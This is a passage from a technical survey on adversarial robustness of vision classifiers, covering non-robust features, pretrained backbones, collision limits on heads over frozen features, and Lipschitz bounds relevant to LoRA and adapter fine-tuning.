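- x₂ to x₁₀₁ each equal 0.2y plus independent normal noise of variance 1.

The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only about 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the mean at 0.2y, which is then two standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 97.7% of the time, compared with 90% for x₁.

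An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.4 can shift each weak coordinate by that amount against the label. This moves the mean of their average to −0.2y, two standard deviations on the wrong side, and reduces the average's accuracy to about 2.3%. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁ with this budget, so a classifier that uses only x₁ stays 90% accurate. After scaling, the average has a usefulness of 0.89 on clean inputs and −0.89 under attack, while x₁ has 0.8 and 0.4, so the better predictor on clean inputs is non-robust. With a budget of only 0.1, the average would still be right about 84% of the time, so whether a feature is robust depends on the budget.

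Tsipras and colleagues prove that high clean accuracy limits robust accuracy in this model. If x₁ matches the label with probability p, and the attacker can shift each weak coordinate by at least twice its mean, then any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.9, a classifier with 98% clean accuracy has at most 18% robust accuracy. Because the bound applies to every classifier, training more weights cannot avoid it. Freezing can add a further limit. If a frozen layer passes on only the average of the weak coordinates, no later classifier can beat guessing under this attack, though a rank-one change to the layer would restore x₁.

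### Noise, spurious correlations and neurons

Non-robust features can tolerate random noise, although they are easy to confuse with noisy features. If each weak coordinate in the toy model moves by 0.4 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the average still classifies about 96.8% of inputs correctly. The attack succeeds because it moves all 100 coordinates in the same direction.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails on data from elsewhere, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. A non-robust feature still predicts the label on new clean images from the same source. A spurious feature may be robust, since changing each pixel by at most 8/255 will not remove a field of grass.

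Under this definition, a feature can be any function of the image, including a weighted sum of many neurons, so it need not correspond to a single neuron. One neuron can also respond to both robust and non-robust patterns.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls this definition vacuous because it is so broad. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data and differs only on perturbed inputs. The objection is fair if non-robust features are treated as a property of the data alone, but it matters less for a particular backbone. Two backbones could agree on every clean image and still differ completely under attack, but the frozen weights of each one determine which of the two functions its later layers receive.

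### Training on images that look mislabelled

To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They then added a small perturbation that made the classifier predict the target class, and relabelled the image with that class. For example, an image that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

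| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from faint robust patterns that the attack adds to the image. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimates that these account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points. The version with fixed targets controls for this. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on the visible dog learns the wrong answer and scores lower on the test. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, must then come from the perturbations.

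The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the relabelled images reached 2.5% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 23.7% when trained on PGD images. Nakkiran also trained a network on nearly black and nearly white images, 10% of which had the wrong label. A simple linear rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network, which had fitted the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

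### How a backbone passes them on

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens to these features in ordinary fine-tuning. It compared a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained from scratch on the target task with the same network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean images. Fine-tuning updated either the head alone or all the weights. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-10 at a very small perturbation budget, apparently 0.5/255. Alphabet is a set of noisy, shifted letters that the group made.

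| Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained, head only | Pretrained, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 | 78.48 / 0.00 | 95.54 / 1.34 |
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 | 86.45 / 3.38 | 89.78 / 15.7 |
| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 | 58.59 / 0.74 | 78.93 / 22.30 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.92 | 59.60 / 0.00 | 99.94 / 2.90 |

On CIFAR-10, a fully fine-tuned pretrained network matches the clean accuracy of one trained from scratch but has almost no resistance to the attack. Head-only networks are the least robust on all seven datasets. PGD-10 overstates the robustness of some networks trained from scratch. Under AutoAttack, the Pets network's accuracy falls to 5.61%, and on flower photographs the pretrained network is more robust (11.35% against 3.48%). The networks trained from scratch are still clearly more robust on CIFAR-10 (18.61% against 0.41%) and Alphabet (99.69% against 0.00%).

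Zhang and colleagues then traced the weakness to the backbone using universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. A pattern computed on the ImageNet network before fine-tuning sharply lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected those trained from scratch. On Alphabet, a pattern computed on the finished fine-tuned network also fooled the network as it was at the start of fine-tuning, so the vulnerable features were there before it trained on the letters.

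Adversarial fine-tuning of the pretrained network largely removes the inherited weakness. It raises accuracy under attack from 1.34% to 74.53% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.90% to 99.79% on Alphabet. On Pets, however, clean accuracy drops from 89.78% to 40.28%. The training could change every weight, so these results don't show that a small module could do the same.

### Entangled patterns and mixed weights

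Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that non-robust features often overlap with robust ones. This overlap would make non-robust features harder to remove. In their account, a robust feature responds to a whole dog, while a non-robust feature responds to a small part of the same pattern, such as the texture of the nose. An attacker can alter that part without visibly changing the dog.

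To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the classifiers would learn only non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on images generated to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the two kinds of features had nothing in common, the classifiers should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the classifiers scored 21% to 23% with random targets and 11% to 14% with fixed targets, which rule out leaked robust features. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, they scored 22% to 24% with fixed targets.

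The overlap is therefore real but modest, at least on CIFAR-10. It is also between patterns in the image, and Springer and colleagues did not show that the same units of the network encode both kinds of feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, do locate a mixture inside individual neurons. They assume that each input combines a few active patterns out of a large dictionary M₁, …, M_d, and they analyse a two-layer network trained on such inputs. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) writes the weights of a neuron i after clean training as

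w_i = Θ(1) · M_j + Σ over j′ ≠ j of Θ(k/d) · M_j′

Here k is roughly the number of patterns active in one input, and Θ means "of the order of". The first term is a robust pattern. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, is a tiny amount of every other pattern. The mixture has little effect on a clean input, because few patterns are active. But an attacker can shift every pattern slightly at once, and these shifts add up as they do across the 100 weak coordinates of the toy model.

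In this analysis, adversarial training keeps the large term and removes the mixture. The proof covers only two-layer networks, but experiments on deeper networks broadly agree with it. Clean training gave a ResNet-34 more than 80% clean accuracy but no robustness. Further adversarial training raised its robust accuracy above 42%, yet barely changed the direction of most neurons' weights.

### Shortcuts and superposition

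*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), questions how useful non-robust features are. They made image sets containing only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier, then trained new networks on each set using supervised learning and three kinds of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy obtained from the original images under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained by the same method but poorly between methods. These results suggest that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

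This narrows the account of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because a supervised backbone will learn shortcuts that predict labels in supervised training. A second result is a more serious challenge. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images with only robust features gives a fairly robust network. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this, one such network scored 12.37% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and other training methods did much worse. Removing non-robust features from the data is evidently not enough, and the way the network computes its features has to change as well.

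Two papers from 2025 trace that problem to superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads off for feature j as

v_j · h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i)

where h is the layer's output, a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural images, which activate few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading. On this view a feature is not robust or brittle in itself. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles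 to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in one that doesn't.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small linear networks that had to pass evidence about many classes through a few dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions the formula predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the head and measured how well the overlap between classes in the head predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Attacks on the ten-dimensional network still succeeded, so overlap in its head explains little of its vulnerability, though overlap in earlier layers might explain more. Stevinson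 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units, they found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet18 they used a proxy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's output from a small number of features, and it made smaller errors on robust models than on standard ones. Less superposition would produce this result, but the evidence is indirect. If they are right, a robust network can store fewer features in the same space. This fits Zhang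 and colleagues' finding that average accuracy under attack after fine-tuning rises with the size of the backbone, from 16.7% to 29.6%, although larger networks differ in other ways too.

### What a small module could repair

None of these papers trains LoRA or adapters against attacks, so their predictions about a small added module are partly inference.

If the only problem is that the network relies on non-robust features, a module can fix it as long as the frozen layers also pass on robust features that the module can separate out. In the toy model, a head that receives x₁ and the average separately only needs to ignore the average. The linear heads that Hua and colleagues trained on standard backbones had almost no robustness, which suggests that a linear head cannot easily separate the two kinds of features at the last layer. A module deeper in the network might still separate them.

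Entanglement makes the module's job harder, because switching off the response to a dog's nose also removes evidence of a dog. The module would have to make the network respond to the nose only when the rest of the dog is present, which requires adding a computation, not just removing one. It would probably need to be nonlinear and act before the network has discarded the rest of the pattern. A weaker module would gain robustness only by losing clean accuracy.

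Removing dense mixtures requires a small correction to most neurons. Training only the head would leave all the mixtures in place. LoRA can adjust every neuron in the matrices it covers, but only along a few shared directions. That may be enough, since Allen-Zhu and Li find that the mixture in each neuron correlates with the same average of the training data. If deep networks behave differently and every neuron has its own mixture, a low-rank change would miss most of the mixtures. A sparse update that reaches most neurons could do better, which would fit the good results Wang and colleagues got by training 5% of the original weights.

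The shortcut account implies that the shortcuts depend on how the backbone was pretrained, so a module that works on a supervised backbone might fail on a self-supervised one. The account gives little indication of how large a module has to be.

Superposition gives some reason for optimism when the new task is narrow. Telling ten classes apart takes far fewer features than an ImageNet backbone stores, so a module could discard most of the others and the interference they cause. But Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can build up interference layer by layer. If so, a module at the end of the network would act too late, and the network would need modules at many depths. Stevinson and colleagues point out that two classification heads of the same rank can have entirely different patterns of interference, so the result would depend on which directions the module changes, not just on its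 low rank.

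## What any classifier on frozen features can achieve

The strictest form of lightweight adaptation freezes the whole backbone and trains only a classifier, or head, on its final features. This can strictly limit how robust the model can be. If an attacker can give images of two classes exactly the same features, no head can classify both correctly, however large it is. This is hard to show in a large backbone, and most of the evidence shows only that the features of different classes come very close together, or that linear heads do badly.

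### The collision argument

Let f be the frozen backbone and h any classifier that receives its output. Take a picture u of a cat and a picture v of a dog. Suppose the attacker can change u into ũ and v into ṽ, both within the budget, so that f(ũ) = f(ṽ). The pair is then a collision. The classifier h receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. If h outputs probabilities, and q_u and q_v are the lowest probabilities the attacker can force it to give the correct classes, then

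q_u + q_v ≤ 1

*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) turns this inequality into an exact limit for two-class problems. The paper builds a graph with one point for each image in a finite dataset and a line between any two images that collide. The inequality must hold for each connected pair, and the paper proves that nothing else restricts the classifier.

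The proof constructs the best classifier from any target probabilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy all the inequalities. At each point z in feature space, the classifier assigns class +1 the highest target among the class +1 images that the attacker can move to z, and assigns class −1 the remaining probability. Every class +1 image then gets at least its target probability. A class −1 image v gets at least 1 − q_w, where w is the class +1 image with the highest target among those that collide with v. The inequality for v and w guarantees that this is at least q_v.

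When all images count equally, the lowest possible error rate is the largest number of colliding pairs that have no image in common, divided by the number of images. If ten cat images all collide with the same dog image, the classifier needs to make only one error, because it can get all ten cats right by misclassifying the dog. If 1,000 images contain 200 colliding pairs with no image in common, no head can exceed 80% robust accuracy.

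Missing some collisions loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The bound is also loose because it allows for a head fitted to exactly these images, which might do worse on new ones. With more than two classes, the inequality still holds for every colliding pair, but a point where three classes collide imposes a stricter limit.

Some collisions already exist in pixel space. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the attacker can turn both into the same image, so even full fine-tuning cannot separate them. Only the collisions that the frozen layers add can contribute to the robustness gap.

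### The ceiling in the toy model

In the toy model of the previous section, suppose the frozen layer passes on only the average of the 100 weak coordinates, which equals 0.2y plus noise n. For every input of class +1 with average 0.2 + n, there is an equally likely input of class −1 with average −0.2 + n. Shifting each coordinate by 0.2 toward the other class moves both averages to n. Every input collides with one from the other class in this way, so no head can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

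A larger shift would be a less effective attack on heads in general. With a shift of 0.4, the sign of the average is wrong 97.7% of the time, so a head that gave the opposite answer would be right that often.

The same reasoning gives the exact ceiling for smaller shifts. The table compares it with the ceiling for a classifier that receives all 101 coordinates, including the robust one, x₁.

| Largest shift per coordinate | Average only | All coordinates | Cost of freezing |
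|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 8.9 points |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 40.0 points |

The frozen layer barely reduces accuracy on clean inputs but reduces it by 40 points under attack. A backbone can therefore seem adequate on clean data even when no head on top of it can be robust.

### Searching for collisions

For real networks, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the smallest budget at which an attacker can give both images in a pair the same features. If f never gives two different inputs the same output, this budget is half the distance between the images, because the attacker has to change both into the same image. If f discards information, the budget can be smaller. Adding layers can reduce this budget but not increase it, since inputs with equal features at one layer have equal features at every later layer.

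For a linear layer f(x) = Lx + k, the best attack moves both images until each has the features of their midpoint. The required budget is

minimum ‖δ‖ such that Lδ = L(v − u)/2

When the budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 (straight-line) length, the solution is half the length of the part of v − u that affects the layer's output. Suppose a layer passes on only the first of two coordinates. The inputs (0, 0) and (2, 10) are about 10.2 apart, so the attacker would need a budget of about 5.1 to make the inputs themselves identical, but only 1 to make the layer's outputs identical.

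A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also discards information. With one ReLU on each coordinate, an attacker can make the inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5) collide with a budget of 5, compared with about 6.0 without the ReLUs. The attacker moves the inputs to (4, 0) and (4, −5), and the ReLUs map both to (4, 0).

With many ReLUs the problem is no longer convex, but if we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and a standard convex program finds the best collision for that setting exactly. The search starts at the midpoint of the two images, where a collision always exists. It solves the convex program, checks whether switching some ReLUs could lower the budget, and if so switches them and solves again. It always ends after finitely many steps, though possibly at a local minimum. Any collision it finds is real, so it still gives a valid bound on error. Bhagoji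 and colleagues also tried a version of PGD, which found far fewer collisions.

They applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 2 to 6. The main network had hidden layers of 300 and 200 units.

- The first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers, immediately raised the lowest achievable loss.
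- The first set of ReLUs raised it considerably again, after both ordinary and adversarial training.
- The second linear layer added little, and the second set of ReLUs added more, mainly in the ordinarily trained network.
- Making the layers two or four times narrower raised the loss further.
- The first linear layer of a convolutional network added nothing, because it produces more numbers than it takes in.

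Adversarially trained layers allowed more robust heads than ordinary layers did, as Hua and colleagues' results with robust backbones suggest. However, some layers trained with a larger budget were less robust than layers trained with a smaller one.

These experiments show that frozen layers can limit how robust any head can be, at least in small networks with few units per layer. The method cannot handle attention, so there is no figure for vision transformers. The cause found in these experiments, a loss of dimensions, also depends on the architecture. For example, activation functions that never give two inputs the same output, such as the leaky ReLU, add no collisions.

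### Near-collisions in large backbones

Researchers have found many pairs of images that almost collide in large networks. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed one image by at most 10/255 per pixel to make its features resemble those of another image, the guide. For 100 random pairs from ImageNet, the network never gave the altered image its original class, and in 95 cases it chose the guide's class. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the network's second-to-last layer. The match was closer in later layers than in earlier ones. An attacker seeking a collision may alter both images, which is easier than matching a fixed guide as in this experiment.

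Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found similar results with modern backbones. Their main model turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 features, so at any image there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change has almost no effect on the features. They also brought an image's features close to those of an arbitrary target, using changes too small to notice, in every case they tried. The method also worked on several other transformers, including Swin.

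None of this proves a ceiling on what a classifier can achieve with frozen features. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a frozen stage gives two inputs different outputs, some later classifier can tell them apart perfectly, even if the outputs differ only in the seventh decimal place. Every classifier is guaranteed to fail only if the outputs are exactly equal, so showing that they are similar, by any measure, is not enough. A classifier that relied on such tiny differences would have to be extremely sensitive and would probably be very hard to train, but those difficulties would count as a shortfall from the ceiling and wouldn't lower it.

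Cakiroglu and colleagues found exact collisions in widely used image preprocessing software, though not in a backbone. Many vision-language models first shrink an image using integer arithmetic, and certain patterns of pixel changes vanish completely in this step. By hiding such a pattern in an image, they produced pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but give the model bit-for-bit identical inputs. Of 20 preprocessing configurations, 17 allowed pairs constructed this way and 3 did not. The size of the pixel changes is not limited, so these pairs provide little evidence about attacks at 8/255. They would also limit full fine-tuning, which leaves the preprocessing unchanged.

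### A bound from mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, tried to bound all heads without searching for collisions. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If I_worst is the information that the features still carry about the input under the worst attack, and the K classes are equally common, then every head satisfies

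robust accuracy ≤ (I_worst + log 2) / log K

On CIFAR-10, they estimated I_worst at close to zero for standard networks. The bound is then log 2 / log 10, or about 30%, which is the lowest value the formula can give for ten classes. For their best adversarially trained network, the estimate is 1.08 and the bound is 77%.

The theorem covers every head, but these percentages are not reliable upper bounds. Zhu and colleagues measured the information in the ten class scores, not in the much larger set of features a new head would normally use. Their estimates also seem far too low to be the true mutual information. A deterministic network that gives 10,000 equally likely images distinct outputs preserves log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of information, which would put the bound well above 100%. The estimates come from a second neural network trained to detect the information, so they may reflect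 how hard the information is to extract more than how much there is.

### Guarantees for linear heads

Linear heads are easier to analyse. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove two theorems about a classifier Wg(x), where g is the frozen backbone and W is the matrix of the head. Both depend on how far an attack can move the features. Averaged over n images, this distance is the sensitivity score

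A = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

The first theorem limits how much an attack can increase the loss. For cross-entropy on a fixed set of images, it becomes

average attacked loss − average clean loss ≤ 2 · max_c ‖W_c‖₂ · A

where W_c is the row of W that produces the score for class c. If the features move by a distance d, that score changes by at most ‖W_c‖d, and cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. The general version adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

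The second theorem concerns single images. Let s_y be the score of the predicted class and s_j the score of another class. The prediction cannot change under attack if, for every allowed δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. If the attack can't move the features that far, it can't change the classifier's prediction.

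Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on adversarially pretrained convolutional backbones with linear heads trained on clean images. The attack strength was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet backbone. Intel Image is a dataset of natural scenes in six classes.

| Backbone | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean / robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
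| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.0% / 16.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition was robust to the attack, as the theorem requires, but many images were robust without meeting it. In the first row, 42.2% of images were robust and only 13.4% met the condition. The bound on the loss is also loose. In the same row, it allows an increase of about 8.6, while the measured increase was 0.74.

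Both theorems give sufficient conditions for robustness, so a backbone that fails them may still support a robust classifier. Suppose a backbone has two features, and an attack can move the second by 100 but cannot move the first. The sensitivity score is then 100, but a head that uses only the first feature is perfectly robust. A high score is a warning about a backbone, but it does not put an upper limit on the robustness of its heads, even linear ones.

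Scores from different backbones are also hard to compare. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the score ten times larger. Comparisons within one backbone are more informative. The ImageNet backbone scores 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of this backbone on clean Fashion-MNIST images, the score fell to 9.0 and robust accuracy rose from 0% to 63.5%. But full fine-tuning on clean images reduced the robustness of the CIFAR-100 backbone, which was much less sensitive on the new tasks. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%.

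Their only direct comparison between standard and adversarial pretraining used a small network that predicts properties of simple shapes, such as position and size. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the score was 29.3 for an untrained network, 23.8 after standard training and 2.3 after adversarial training, so standard training barely reduced the features' sensitivity.

### Linear heads and larger heads

A nonlinear head can sometimes classify attacked images correctly when no linear head can. Suppose a backbone outputs a single number, which is −1 or 1 for images of class A and 0 for images of class B, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.4. The two classes' shifted values never overlap, and a head that answers A whenever the number is more than 0.5 away from zero is always right. A linear head has only one threshold, so it must misclassify at least one of the three groups of images (those at −1, 0 and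 1).

Zhu and colleagues compared a linear head with a two-layer head on CIFAR-10, using a frozen encoder trained on clean images without labels. When only the head was adversarially trained, the linear head reached 10.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and the two-layer head reached 15.1%. With an encoder trained to keep its information under attack, the figures were 25.2% and 31.5%. The two-layer head added about 5 or 6 points with either encoder, while changing the encoder added 15 or 16. They conclude that a robust classifier cannot be found on the standard features, but testing two small heads is not enough to establish that.

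The very low scores of linear probes on standard backbones cannot be the best those features allow. A head that ignores the image and always answers "cat" gets 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. The linear probe that Hua and colleagues trained on a standard ViT-B got 0.21%, at least 9.8 points below the best possible head. Poor local minima are an unlikely cause, because the adversarial cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights of a linear head when the attack is exact. A more likely cause is that training minimises this loss rather than the number of errors. A head that always gives the correct class a probability of 30% and a wrong class 40% is always wrong, but its loss of about 1.2 is lower than the 2.3 of a head that gives every class 10%.

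A larger head cannot help once the frozen layers have lost the necessary information. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) shows this for clean data. A nonlinear head on a frozen encoder had a persistently higher loss than a fully fine-tuned network, and the difference closely matched the information about the label that the encoder had discarded. A similar experiment with adversarial attacks and increasingly large heads could show how much of the robustness gap on a standard backbone comes from the head being linear.

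### Keeping only the more robust directions

If a frozen backbone mixes robust and non-robust features, a head might do better by using only the robust ones. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, do this to a finished network without any further training. They compute the covariance of the last-layer features over the training set and split it into eigenvectors uᵢ, the independent directions in which the features vary, with variances λᵢ. For each class c, with head weights w_c, every direction gets the score

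λᵢ · (w_c · uᵢ)²

The method keeps the K directions with the highest scores for each class, pools them, and removes the part of the head's weights that lies outside them. The network's size and speed stay the same.

Singh and colleagues derive the score from a lower bound on robustness, which subtracts the possible effect of an attack from the useful signal. They bound that effect by the same amount for every projection, so the best projection is the one that keeps the most signal. The score therefore does not measure how far an attack can move the features in each direction. In a real backbone, an attack may move the features much further in some directions than in others, and a direction with a strong signal could still be easy to attack.

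The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using 40-step PGD at 8/255. Each pair of figures gives accuracy before and after the projection.

| Training of the original network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% |
| Standard, on images built to contain robust features | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% |
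| Adversarial, TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% |

All the high robust accuracies come from adversarially trained backbones, where the projection adds 1 to 2 points. On a standard backbone, the projection lowers clean accuracy by almost 7 points, and robust accuracy is still below the 10% that always predicting the same class would achieve. The robust directions that this method finds easily contribute very little on a standard backbone.

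The gains on adversarially trained backbones call for some caution because PGD overestimated the robustness of some of the original networks. The PGD-trained network had 42.20% accuracy when attacked directly, but only 34.80% on images computed to fool its projected version. A direct attack should be at least as strong as one borrowed from another network, so this one missed many adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, which gives a more reliable comparison, the projection raised accuracy from 59.53% to 60.72% on a stronger CIFAR-10 network and from 31.08% to 31.29% on a CIFAR-100 network. Tuning K increased these gains slightly.

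The projected head is still a linear head on the same frozen features. Its higher score therefore shows that the original head fell slightly short of what a linear head can achieve, and the method can never do better than the best linear head on these features.

### Trainable parts inside the backbone

LoRA, adapters, deep prompts and bias tuning can exceed these limits because they change the representation. Two images that collide in the pretrained network may have different features after training changes an early layer. A proof of a similar limit for one of these methods would have to show that enough collisions remain for every setting of its trainable parameters. Only collisions in the layers before the first trainable part are certain to remain, because only those layers are the same for every setting.

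When LoRA starts in the first attention block of a ViT-Base, the only learned matrix before it is the patch embedding, which maps the 768 pixel values of each image patch to 768 numbers. If this matrix is invertible, it adds no collisions, so the collision argument gives LoRA the same ceiling as full fine-tuning. An adapter placed only in the last few layers comes after many more frozen layers, and collisions in those layers would limit it just as they limit a head.

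A robust setting may not exist even when no ceiling has been proven, because the frozen matrices still restrict what the later layers can compute. But a very small change in the right place can make a large difference. In the toy model, the rank-one change that restores x₁ raises the ceiling at a shift of 0.2 from 50% to 90%.

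## What the Lipschitz constants of frozen layers imply

Collisions limit what a head can do with frozen features, but they rarely limit LoRA or adapters, which change the features. Another argument seems to apply to every lightweight method, because it concerns only how much the frozen layers magnify small changes. It has four steps:

1. The frozen layers turn some small changes in the input into much larger changes in their output.
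2. The later layers receive these larger changes.
3. A small trainable module cannot shrink them without also losing the signal that the network needs to classify clean images.
4. No setting of the trainable parameters can therefore raise robustness above some limit.

The first step holds for standard backbones, since tiny perturbations change their predictions. But the conclusion does not follow, because later layers can be insensitive to a large change, and a large change need not alter the prediction if the classes are even further apart. The third step is the most plausible reason to expect a limit, and it can be made mathematically exact for low-rank updates.

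### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call a function f globally K-Lipschitz if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖₂

for every pair of inputs u and v. The smallest such K is the function's global Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. A local constant covers only the inputs in some region, such as the images within the attacker's budget around one photograph. Local constants matter more for robustness, because the attacker never leaves that region.

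For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the largest singular value of W, or its spectral norm. Any matrix can be written as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the input directions vᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions uᵢ. The layer turns a change of length 1 along vᵢ into a change of length σᵢ along uᵢ. The bias b has no effect, since it cancels in f(u) − f(v). Among the nonlinear functions, ReLU has a constant of 1, GELU (the usual choice in vision transformers) about 1.13, and softmax 1/2.

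When one function follows another, their constants multiply to give an upper bound:

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f)

Applying this rule layer by layer gives the product bound for a whole network. A block with constant K contributes a factor of 1 + K because of its residual connection. ViT-Base has 24 such blocks, so if each had a constant of 1, the bound would be 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

Dot-product attention usually has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because the amount it can stretch a small change in the input grows with the size of the input. It has local constants, but the known bounds on them vary widely. One bound that Luo and colleagues cite contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For a ViT with 197 tokens, this factor is about 39,000 before the weights are included. A later bound grows roughly with √n, which is about 14 for the same ViT. Both bounds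 apply to the same layer, so much of their size comes from the method of proof.

Researchers can also estimate a local Lipschitz constant by searching for the input change that alters the output most relative to its own size, as *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) does with a version of PGD. This search gives an underestimate because it may miss the worst case, whereas multiplying the layers' constants gives an overestimate. An adversarially trained network can have a local constant far below its global one, according to the same paper.

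### Why a large constant does not prove fragility

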